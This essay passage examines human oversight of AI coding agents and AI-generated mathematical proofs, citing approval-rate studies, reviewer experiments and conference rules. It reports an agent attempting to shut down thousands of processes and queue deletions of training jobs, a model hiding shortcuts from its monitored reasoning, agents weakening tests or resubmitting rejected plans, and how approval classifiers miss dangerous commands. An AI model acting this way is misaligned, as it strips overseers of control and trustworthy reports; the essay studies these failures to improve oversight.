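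In Anthropic's earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had attempted something beyond what an employee wanted. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. Someone who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the check responded to the facts but failed to track the user's reasons. The user is better placed than any model to judge what she has agreed to, provided she reads the approval request.

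Anthropic has strengthened the check since then, but it still advises people to personally review Claude's high-stakes changes to live systems. The developer Simon Willison accepted that the new default was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but pointed out that the check had still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic's advice depends on people reading carefully, which may be easier if Claude asks them only occasionally, though the experiment did not test that.

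### Watching and interrupting

Programmers seem to rely less on approving each action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any approvals in roughly 20% of them, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, and half of all turns are shorter than about 45 seconds.

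Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving steps to watching the work and intervening when needed. This is plausible, since someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. However, the study measured turning off approvals and interrupting separately, so the people who did one may not be the ones who did the other. Users who reached 750 sessions with Claude Code may also have differed from other users from the start.

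Not every interruption is an act of oversight. In about a third of cases, people stepped in to correct Claude or give it missing technical information. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Sometimes people stopped it because they had enough help to carry on alone. Watching also becomes less realistic as the work gets longer. By early January, about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, and few programmers are likely to follow the screen for that long.

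*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, 57% of whom said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. About half had intervened because the agent chose a poor approach or changed more than they had asked for. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People therefore seem to watch mainly for departures from what they wanted, which may also be why they reject so many plans.

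Anthropic used its February findings to argue against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because such rules would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company would benefit from fewer such rules, but the later experiment with the testers supports this argument. Anthropic also said that people must be in a position to intervene when it matters. Whether they are in that position is harder to establish than whether someone clicked "approve", and turning off the prompts doesn't put them there.

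### Reviewing the finished code

Programmers who ignore the prompts and concentrate on the result, as they might reasonably do, can catch bad code, but they can't tell from the code whether the agent deleted a database or sent a private file somewhere along the way, because neither action need leave a trace there. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

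Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were not more careful with approvals. Of this group, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't heard of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, so it probably isn't just that heavy users hear of more problems and approve more requests. The survey doesn't show why the gap exists, but it gives little reason to expect that warnings alone would help.

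Code review also suffers when agents produce more code than people can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had roughly doubled. The company's total had more than tripled since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

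The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer left a written comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half.

The typical reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading, since good code needs no correction. But if reviewers had read the additional code as closely as before and found as much to say about it, commented reviews should have increased too. AI tools may explain some of the difference, since they could have raised the same points first.

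He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automated reviews were good enough, or the human reviews that disappeared had not been catching many faults. But somebody has to notice a fault before undoing the change that caused it, and these measures would miss code that works today but is hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit developers' spending on it, so other firms may get different results.

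### Checking without finding the fault

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested reviewers more directly by asking 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests did not detect. The instructions explained that these tests covered only basic functions, but participants found and fixed the hidden fault in only 28 of 71 cases. When they missed it, they were usually confident that the code met all the requirements.

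In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but often their extra checks could not have exposed the fault. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, a participant produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it.

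A log of clicks and test runs, such as a company might show a court, can look the same whether or not the reviewer examined what mattered. The most useful signs in the experiment were less visible. People who fixed the fault spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, and typed for a smaller share of that time, perhaps because they were reading and thinking.

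Participants also did better just after something had visibly gone wrong. When a task with a hidden fault came straight after one in which the tests had failed, they fixed the fault in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one faultless task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the experience of Anthropic's testers, who had usually seen only harmless requests before the dangerous one.

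More skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden faults. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is a reason not to assume that people will become better overseers just by using agents more.

Anthropic's June study also found that expertise helped, but it defined expertise differently, as how well a person understood the task at hand, whatever their profession. A model rated each person's understanding. An accountant who had never used Python could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules the program had to enforce and noticed when it broke one. Sessions with novices reached what the study called verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Experts were also much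 more likely to recover when something went wrong. Each of their instructions set off about twelve actions, compared with five for a novice, so they did not get these results by supervising every step.

Some of this result may be built into the ratings. The model judged expertise partly by how precisely people directed Claude and whether they corrected it, and people who do these things are likely to succeed more often. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the person had achieved their aim and there was at least one firm sign of it, such as passing tests. But the faulty code in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had passed its tests, so a confident programmer who missed a hidden fault could have counted as a success.

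## Mathematicians who sign proofs found by AI

Code can pass its tests and still contain a fault, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in a suitable language. Mathematicians can therefore be surer than programmers that a result is correct. Their problem is that a person can now publish a correct proof without having found it or being able to explain it.

In November 2026 three computer scientists settled a decades-old question about minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) shows how to find one without random choices, in time that grows in proportion to the size of the network.

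According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the best earlier method was already almost as fast as the new algorithm. It was slower only by a factor called the inverse Ackermann function, which stays below five for any network that anyone could store. Researchers also had a method that was as fast as the new one but used random choices. The new algorithm will therefore save little computing time, and its value lies mostly in what people can learn from it.

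Aaronson quotes the three as writing that the main ideas "were entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then verified the proof carefully, simplified it and clarified it.

### What the three authors controlled

The quoted statement leaves out who chose the problem and what the mathematicians asked Astra to do. If they chose the problem, they set the goal, but the problem was famous and many others could have typed it in. They also ran the model on its high-effort settings, which probably improved their chances but would have suited many other problems, just as Zapruder's colour film would have suited many other subjects.

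By their own account, Khanna and his colleagues contributed very little, while Astra worked out the main ideas. A photographer has no control while the shutter is open either, but usually knows roughly what picture to expect. The mathematicians could foresee what the theorem would state but not the argument for it, which was what researchers had lacked.

The mathematicians had more control once they had a proof to examine. If they had found a gap, they could have asked Astra to repair it or withheld the paper. Their checking was real oversight if they would have noticed a serious gap, whether or not the proof had one.

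The mathematicians could also change one step of the proof without changing the rest, which Jason Allen could not do with an image in Midjourney. Replacing a long argument with a shorter one requires knowing what the argument must achieve, so simplifying the proof is better evidence that they understood it than checking it is. The simplifications would be weaker evidence if Astra had suggested them too.

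Nobody has tested this account, or Sarony's description of his work. But the mathematicians' account is easier to believe because they give away most of the credit, whereas Sarony's description won him a copyright.

Less detailed disclosures are harder to interpret. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on another classic network problem, acknowledges that two versions of Astra "assisted with the development of some proofs". Those proofs might include the central one or only routine steps.

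Such acknowledgements have quickly become common. Abrishami, writing for the research group Epoch AI, found that the share of math preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). In August, 6% credited AI with a substantial research contribution. These figures depend on what people choose to disclose, so they can't show how many relied on AI without mentioning it.

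### What a signature certifies

Readers used to be able to assume that a mathematician who signed a paper had found the result, vouched for its correctness and understood it. There were exceptions, such as co-authors who knew only their own part, but finding a proof by hand normally required understanding it. With AI, people can easily do one of these things without the others.

Readers may now learn little from a paper's byline about who originated its result, as two cryptography papers show. Scientific American reports that Seyoon Ragavan, an MIT graduate student, and the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai submitted separate proofs of the same result on the same day. Both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Mathematicians have often made the same discovery independently, so the coincidence alone proves little. But if either paper had never existed, the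 other would still have made the model's ideas public that day.

The two cryptography papers presumably differ in wording, as two photographers' portraits of the same person differ, but mathematicians give credit mainly for ideas. Copyright protects only the wording, so a person could own the text of a paper without deserving credit for the discovery.

In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, the mathematician Qi Guo (2026) proposes giving no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would go to the remaining contributions, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or taking responsibility. Under this rule, Khanna and his colleagues would keep credit for taking responsibility for the result, and perhaps for choosing the problem. But the rule measures how scarce a contribution is rather than who made it. A mathematician who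 worked out the same proof alone would get no credit for it if standard tools could reproduce it, even though she controlled every step.

Computers can now establish that a proof is correct almost without human help. In the proof-checking language Lean, a program accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. Aaronson considers this a much higher standard than journals normally demand. One proof that OpenAI released in October 2026 settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate, though apparently no human had understood it at the time (Aaronson 2026, *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, and his earlier posts).

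*What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He published a four-page announcement and 17 million lines of Lean. Reading those lines at one per second, without sleeping, would take more than six months.

A person still has to make sure that the formal theorem means the same as the one in English. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles that the International Mathematical Union endorsed, warns that this translation can go wrong. The risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and many mathematicians know exactly what it should be, but greater for a theorem that rests on new definitions. A mathematician who signs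 a Lean-checked proof is therefore mainly vouching for the statement and its definitions, because Lean has already checked the steps.

### Why understanding matters

The judges in Sarony's case only had to decide who could stop others from copying his photograph, so they didn't ask him to explain why silver salts darken in light. His customers could also enjoy the photograph without that explanation.

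The *Leiden Declaration* describes proofs as both establishing that their conclusions are true and helping people understand why. A mathematician who knows which step removed the extra factor from the spanning-tree algorithm might remove a similar factor elsewhere, or see why the same method would fail. Someone who knows only that Lean accepted the proof can use the theorem but can't apply the idea behind it to other problems.

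Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist married to Aaronson, had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture since about 2009. When OpenAI released its proof, she told him that the write-up was impossible to read without AI help. According to Aaronson, she spent almost all of the next few weeks studying it with several leading experts and GPT-6 Astra, and then gave two talks about it in Berkeley. She identified a new kind of code as the main innovation and picked out smaller tricks that might be useful elsewhere, information the Lean certificate had not given mathematicians.

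Understanding also affects whether someone can answer for a text. Bjerre (2026), in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, discusses a Danish entrepreneur who used AI while writing his autobiography. The culture minister concluded that the entrepreneur had not written it himself. Bjerre defines the author as the person who can answer for a text, and thinks AI does harm only when it erodes people's ability to understand, evaluate, redirect and answer for the work.

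By that standard Khanna and his colleagues are authors, though they seem to have done little redirecting. Bjerre supports his view with a trial in which the diagnostic accuracy of 70 clinicians rose from 75 to 82 per cent when they used AI as a second opinion. In the spanning-tree work, by contrast, Astra proposed the answer and the people gave the second opinion. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well people judge an argument they would not have thought of.

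### Who may sign

The *Leiden Declaration*, which more than 2,600 people have signed, states that credit and responsibility "continue to belong to humans". Khanna and his colleagues separated credit from responsibility by putting their own names on the paper and crediting the main ideas to Astra. *mathematics is not rational really*, a post on the blog Silicon Reckoner, interprets the declaration's statement as a political decision about who counts as an author. That interpretation makes the statement easier to defend, because mathematicians can decide to give jobs and prizes only to people without pretending that people had every idea.

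Publishers give a different reason for excluding AI. According to *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that AI tools cannot be authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper. *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the Association for Computing Machinery's rule that every author must be "an identifiable human being".

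OpenAI listed only itself as the author of its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a question in geometry. When a blogger named the employees who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the result was the whole company's achievement. In an 1883 case about a photograph of cricketers, Lord Justice Bowen had excluded from authorship those who merely contributed the money or the machinery. Bubeck could answer that OpenAI's machinery found the idea, whereas the camera only recorded the cricketers. But readers can't learn from a company's name which person, if any, understands the proof.

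Anthropic has taken a different approach at least once. Aaronson says that one of its models supplied the crucial idea for faster solutions to two classic problems. The company paid the computer scientists Virginia Williams and Josh Alman to write up and announce the results in a form people could follow. Their names are mainly evidence that two experts chosen by the company understood the work.

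### Testing authors with a video

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now asks for evidence of understanding. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can use AI to make progress on important problems without understanding them or their field. The organisers feared a flood of papers, many of them mediocre, and talks by speakers who could not answer basic questions.

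The organisers of the 2027 STOC conference allow each author at most five submissions, publish every submission with its authors' names, and require a video in which an author explains the work. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires all authors to be human and to take full responsibility for the contents. They may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. The public list of submissions contains 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. The limit of five could not have prevented this growth if most of it came from people submitting only one or two papers each.

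According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the problem, its context, the main ideas of the proof and the chief difficulties. At least one author must appear in the video and give the talk themselves. This should expose somebody who generated a paper overnight and never studied it, but only if a reviewer watches, which reviewers don't have to do. If every paper had a video, watching each once would take between 555 and 833 hours in total, or roughly a working day for each of the committee's 99 members.

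An author could pass by rehearsing a script written by AI. This is easier in a recording, because nobody can interrupt. STOC allows AI to help prepare the slides and organise the talk, but the author's own understanding should show. A listener might ask which step of the spanning-tree proof removes the extra factor, then why that step would not have worked in the older algorithm. An author can prepare for the first question, but it's hard to prepare for every follow-up. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, recommend that departments rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination, for instance when hiring, and not treat papers alone as decisive.

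Preparing with AI isn't necessarily cheating. Moshkovitz used Astra to study the Unique Games proof, and if an author learns a proof as thoroughly as she did, it doesn't matter for STOC's purposes who or what taught it. The conference wants speakers who can explain their results, and someone who learned the proof last week may do that very well.

The video is much less useful as a test of control. Moshkovitz could record an excellent one about a proof she had no part in producing. A mathematician who found every idea herself could also fail, because reviewers may reject a paper solely for a poor talk.

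Authors had to submit their papers by 2 November 2026 and their videos by 16 November, and the instructions forbid using the video to correct an error or supply a missing proof. An author who first studied the paper on 3 November could therefore learn it well enough to pass, but could no longer change the submission. Khanna and his colleagues posted their paper three weeks after the deadline, so the rule did not apply to them. By their account, they checked and simplified the proof before posting the paper. If they published Astra's original proof alongside their own version, readers could see what they had changed.

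## Testing the photographic criteria on the oversight of agents

Most signs of control are weak evidence, because someone who controls nothing can often produce them too. A mathematician can explain a proof well on video without having influenced it, and a doctor can sign a file without reading it. To find out whether a person really oversees an AI agent, we therefore have to ask what each sign would look like if the person were only pretending.

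Every act that judges and critics credited to photographers has some counterpart in overseeing an agent:

| Photographic criterion | Counterpart with an agent | Sign that an outsider could observe | How a nominal overseer could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrangement | Setting the task, its limits and the conditions for stopping | The agent acts differently when the person changes a limit | Copy a template that permits everything |
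| Technical settings | Choosing the model, tools, permissions and budget | The person can name something that a setting prevented | Present the defaults as choices |
| Timing | Interrupting, or answering when the agent asks | Interventions come before mistakes and risky steps | Pause the agent at harmless moments |
| Selection | Choosing among plans, drafts or results | The person turns down good candidates that don't fit the purpose, and chooses similarly from a fresh set | Ask for four and take the first |
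| Later correction | Editing or undoing the agent's work | The person finds faults that somebody planted | Reword a few sentences |
| Effective cause | Making a difference to the outcome | Outcomes get worse when an automatic approver takes over | Refuse a few requests at random |
| Effort | Spending time on reading and checking | The time is long enough for the work | Leave the file open |

### Which signs are hard to fake

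Technical settings are the easiest to exaggerate, as the judge did when he counted colour film among Abraham Zapruder's choices. Claude Code users can write rules in advance that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that about half of those who worked from the command line had done so by June 2026, but that 5% of the rules allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive as the first, because such a program can also delete files or send data. A user with either kind of rule could truthfully tell an auditor that she had customised her permissions. Organisations can also list actions that auto mode must never permit, even when a user asks for them. Such a list is better evidence, because it blocks specific actions the agent might otherwise have taken.

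Measuring effort is mainly useful for showing that oversight did not happen. Cigna's doctors could not have read a file in 1.2 seconds, but a doctor who kept one open for ten minutes might have been answering email. Counting messages is no better as evidence of oversight. Before their programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said that even a long exchange could be mindless if the user mostly replied "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Another wrote long prompts when thinking and short ones when not, but a short prompt can also come from someone who knows exactly what they want.

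A studio operator watched the sitter's face to judge when to squeeze the rubber bulb, and a person overseeing an agent must also recognise the moment to interrupt. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. The button helps only if the person notices a reason to press it in time. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that systems should pass only higher-impact or uncertain actions to human reviewers. This would spare reviewers many pointless prompts, but they would never see a dangerous action that the software had classed as safe.

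Selection and later correction are easier to test, because an organiser can plant a bad candidate or a fault and see whether the person catches it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists further precautions, such as having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, requiring written reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of their agreements. An audit of refusals alone would miss the cases where a nominal reviewer approved something they should have caught. Recording an independent judgement gives stronger evidence than written reasons, which AI can supply, but it takes almost as long as doing the work without the machine. For an agent that acts dozens of times an hour, it is practical only for a few important decisions.

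### Arranging what an agent may do

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest counterpart to arranging a scene. Its example is an agent that works as a secretary to the head of a research group. The agent sorts her mail, drafts replies, and schedules or declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. She would have little reason to use the agent if she had to approve every item, but if she looked only at overall patterns afterwards, she would often notice a problem after it had already caused harm.

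They propose that she give the agent what they call a normative agenda before it starts. In it, she lists the purposes of the work and which come first when they conflict, for example that students have priority over journalists. She specifies what the agent may and may not do, so she might let it decline meetings but not forward unpublished manuscripts. She includes the reasons for these rules, such as her duty to her students, to guide the agent when no rule applies. She also specifies when the agent must stop and ask her, perhaps when a stranger wants confidential data or when it has declined three students in a week.

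An agenda can prevent a fault that she might miss even if she approved every action. Suppose the agent declines several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a full afternoon. Students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on them. She could have agreed with every refusal and still object to the pattern. Baum and colleagues therefore extend the idea of tracking so that the agent responds to her plans, duties and values as well as to the immediate reasons for a single act.

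The French lawyer Thomas would have objected that the user does all this thinking too early, since the agent then acts without her. Baum and colleagues accept that the agent acts without her, but they don't expect her to get the agenda right the first time. After each stretch of work, she compares what the agent did with what she had asked for and revises the agenda before the next, much as a photographer studies the prints from one sitting before arranging another. She also has an advantage over the photographer, because the agent can stop halfway and ask her.

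For this to work, Baum and colleagues set three conditions:

1. She must be able to express her reasons with their exceptions. The rule about declining press requests, for instance, should give way when the journalist is also a long-standing collaborator.
2. She must be able to compare the agent's record with the agenda across many actions. A million justifications that only a machine can read would not help her.
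3. Her revisions must change the agent's behaviour reliably, and soon enough to affect the work she inspects next.

The framework also helps identify who is responsible for a failure. If she never mentioned confidentiality, or never read the records, the fault is hers. If she clearly forbade the agent to forward manuscripts and it forwarded one anyway, its supplier has to answer for that. Baum and colleagues add that even if she did everything right and could not have foreseen the harm, she owes the people harmed an explanation because she had the chance to take precautions, though they don't mean that she deserves blame.

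Their account is philosophical, and they report no trial of such agendas. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who approved actions one at a time. Those rules were much cruder than an agenda, but the result is a reason not to assume that deciding earlier alone makes people better overseers.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge several limits. An organisation could treat the agenda and the inspections as a formality, producing documents that satisfy a regulator but change nothing. The work also takes time that a person without support may not have. Their account of responsibility covers one person in charge of one or more agents, not several people who share the task or an institution acting as the overseer, so it would need to be extended to fit a company like Uber.

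They also think that current systems do not fully meet the three conditions, and conclude that organisations should put off high-risk uses until the systems do. This conclusion depends on their premise that high-risk agents need this kind of oversight. For a secretary who uses an agent for low-stakes work, an imperfect agenda may be good enough. She can rewrite the agent's instructions in a minute, though finding out whether it follows them will take longer.

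Keeping the agenda up to date can also become harder over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that prolonged use of automated systems weakens the skills that oversight requires. Much of their evidence comes from chatbots and other kinds of automation, so the size of the effect for agents is uncertain. But a group leader who has not handled her own mail for two years may no longer know that students write late, and would then not think to protect them.

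### Replacing the overseer

One way to test whether an overseer is an effective cause, in Brett's sense, is to replace her with somebody who approves everything, leave the rest unchanged, and see how often the outcome changes.

The approval rates for Claude Code allow a first estimate of how often a person's answer makes a difference compared with automatic approval. Users did not approve 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans. By this measure, their answers made a difference thirteen times as often on plans as on prompts.

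These percentages describe people's answers, and a different answer doesn't always produce a different outcome. When a user refuses a command, the agent may reach the same result with another one. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users specify whether they are denying a single action or ruling out an entire approach, which would make a refusal harder to get around. The agent may also resubmit a rejected plan with one sentence changed. The percentages also leave out whatever people achieved before the agent asked, for example by describing the task well.

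The automatic approver can stand in only for somebody whose job is to say yes or no. For an arrangement, the suitable comparison is the product's default settings or, in Sarony's case, a photographer who let Wilde sit as he liked. For a selection, it is somebody who takes the first candidate. The group leader could run last week's requests through a copy of her agent without her rule about students. If the copy declined the same meetings, the rule did not affect that week's decisions.

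Even the best overseer has nothing to correct when the agent makes no mistakes, so a low score doesn't prove that the oversight exists in name only. The replacement is therefore most informative when approval would be wrong, as with the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

### Whether refusals follow danger

An overseer could improve her score on the replacement test by refusing requests at random. To detect this, compare her with somebody who refuses just as often but does not read the requests:

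gap = share of dangerous requests refused − share of all requests refused

The gap between the share of dangerous requests a reviewer refuses and the share of all requests they refuse is zero if they approve everything or refuse everything. It is also about zero if they refuse 3% of requests at random, because they will stop about 3% of the dangerous ones. A perfect reviewer would have a gap of nearly 100 points if dangerous requests were rare. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, and Claude Code users refuse 3% of all prompts, which gives a gap of about 11 points. Testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts refused about 5% of dangerous commands, which reduces the gap to about 2 points.

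The calculation is only illustrative, because the 3% comes from users working on their own projects and the other figures come from paid testers. If the testers refused 10% of everything they saw, their overall gap was less than 4 points. The late gap of 2 points could be too low, because people may refuse fewer harmless requests as they tire. If they refused only 1% of them, the late gap would be 4 points. A company that wanted a reliable number would have to measure both rates in the same people at the same stage of their work.

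Even so, these rates show that the replacement test is a poor measure of safety. If 100 of every 100,000 prompts were dangerous, users would change about 3,000 outcomes by refusing prompts, but only 14 of the refused prompts would be dangerous. Users would approve the other 86 dangerous ones. Many of the remaining refusals may still be sensible, for instance because Claude was about to edit the wrong file.

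Anthropic's figures also don't show whether people reject bad plans. To find out, someone would have to slip in plans with a serious flaw, such as moving customer records without a backup, and check whether people reject them more often than sound ones.

### How much a yes or no can convey

Information theory sets an upper limit on what a person can contribute through an answer. If a person refuses with probability *p*, one answer carries at most

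H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the information in the toss of a fair coin. The more predictable an answer is, the less it can convey.

| What the person does | Most that it can convey |
|---|---|
| Answers a permission prompt, refusing 3% of the time | 0.19 bits |
| Answers a plan, rejecting 39% of the time | 0.96 bits |
| Picks one of 27 pictures, each equally likely | 4.8 bits |

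This limits a person's influence because her knowledge can affect the outcome only through her actions. A programmer may know that last night's backup failed, that a colleague is using the database, and that the customer would accept a delay. If she can only click "approve" or "refuse", none of these reasons reaches the agent. Five prompts together have about the capacity of one plan, so a session with dozens of prompts allows more total influence than one plan does, but she has to exercise it through many small questions. Jason Allen's choice of one image from about 2,500 could carry at most 11.3 bits, which fits the earlier estimate that he could get about ten yes-or-no features right by choosing alone.

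Capacity measures how much information a person's choices can convey, not how good those choices are. Somebody who picked one of Sarony's 27 pictures blindfolded would convey as many bits as Sarony did, and somebody who tossed a coin over each plan would convey slightly more than Claude Code's users do. A good overseer may convey very little. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and she refuses exactly those, each answer carries about 0.01 bits, while each answer from a careless colleague who refuses 3% at random carries 0.19. A low figure is a problem only if the overseer had more to convey and was unable to.

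Designers can raise the limit by letting people do more than answer yes or no. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers both a simple confirmation and "return of control". The second lets a person change the details of an action or add information before it goes ahead. Somebody asked to approve a payment to the wrong supplier could then correct the name. Rules set in advance can also carry more information than a single approval. The four rules in Yan's experiment had three settings each, which allowed 81 combinations, or up to 6.3 bits, and each rule applied to many later actions.

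### Actions that nobody can undo

Some of the photographic criteria work less well for agents, because an overseer can't always discard an action as a photographer discards a bad plate. Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. Auto mode caught the commands before they ran. Someone inspecting the results afterwards would have been too late to prevent the damage.

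*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency switches and rollbacks may also fail when an agent's actions are irreversible. An overseer can still select among plans and correct drafts before the agent acts, but she cannot rely on doing either afterward.

Limits set in advance can restore some of that control by turning an agent's actions into drafts. If an agent can write emails but not send them, a person can choose which to send, much as a photographer chooses which negatives to print. A programmer can likewise have an agent work on a copy of a database. Zhu and Cai suggest that a laboratory system with safety interlocks that can run only approved procedures may deserve more trust than an agent that seems less consequential but has unrestricted access to networks and passwords.

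But sometimes the irreversible act is the purpose of the task, as when an agent pays a bill. Somebody then has to judge the payment beforehand or accept that a limit on the amount is the only protection. A limit also covers only the dangers its author foresaw. The group leader might let the agent forward papers to fellow researchers one at a time, and discover a month later that it has sent out half her unpublished work.

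### Reasoning that leaves things out

A photograph can mislead, as Alexander Gardner's picture of a dead soldier does if he moved the body. Unlike a camera, an AI model can write out its reasoning as it works, and overseers may rely on this to understand what it did, but the reasoning is sometimes incomplete. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) of Google give an example from a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well as to its solutions, where it was meant to apply.

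*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. During training, features that suggested shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words about shortcuts became 61% less common in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the model to mention them less. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving when it was getting worse.

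This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so it doesn't show how often such omissions occur in use, but it does show one way agents differ from cameras. A photographic plate records a clock whether or not anyone will look for it, while in this run the model's account changed because something was checking it. The 39% rejection rate for plans is less reassuring for the same reason. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, but approving the plan controls the work only if the agent follows it.

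Limits set in advance help here because other software can enforce them regardless of what the model writes. If an agent has no permission to change the test files, it can't make a faulty program pass by weakening the tests. A log kept by the computer can show that a file is missing when the agent has reported the job complete. But a program that gives the right answers only for the supplied examples breaks no access rule, and somebody has to test it on new examples to find that shortcut.

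### Permission to refuse

Sarony owned his studio and could reject any picture. Richardson, his employee, might have needed permission to do so. Most people who oversee agents at work are closer to Richardson's position. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that poorly designed oversight can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent. For the same reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that naming a manager who can neither understand nor change a system fails the tracing condition.

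The photographic criteria can miss this problem because they assume that a person is free to act on their own judgement. A test with planted requests can also miss it if the test leaves out the deadlines and the manager that discourage a reviewer from refusing in ordinary work.

An organisation can give a reviewer some of the missing authority in advance by making the agent stop at certain points until she approves. She then doesn't need anyone's permission to hold up the work. This protects her only as long as her manager cannot quietly remove the stopping points. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an employer's policies may shape what a person can put in an agenda. If only the manager can change the agenda, and the manager also finds out what the agent has done, the manager may be the person who really oversees it.
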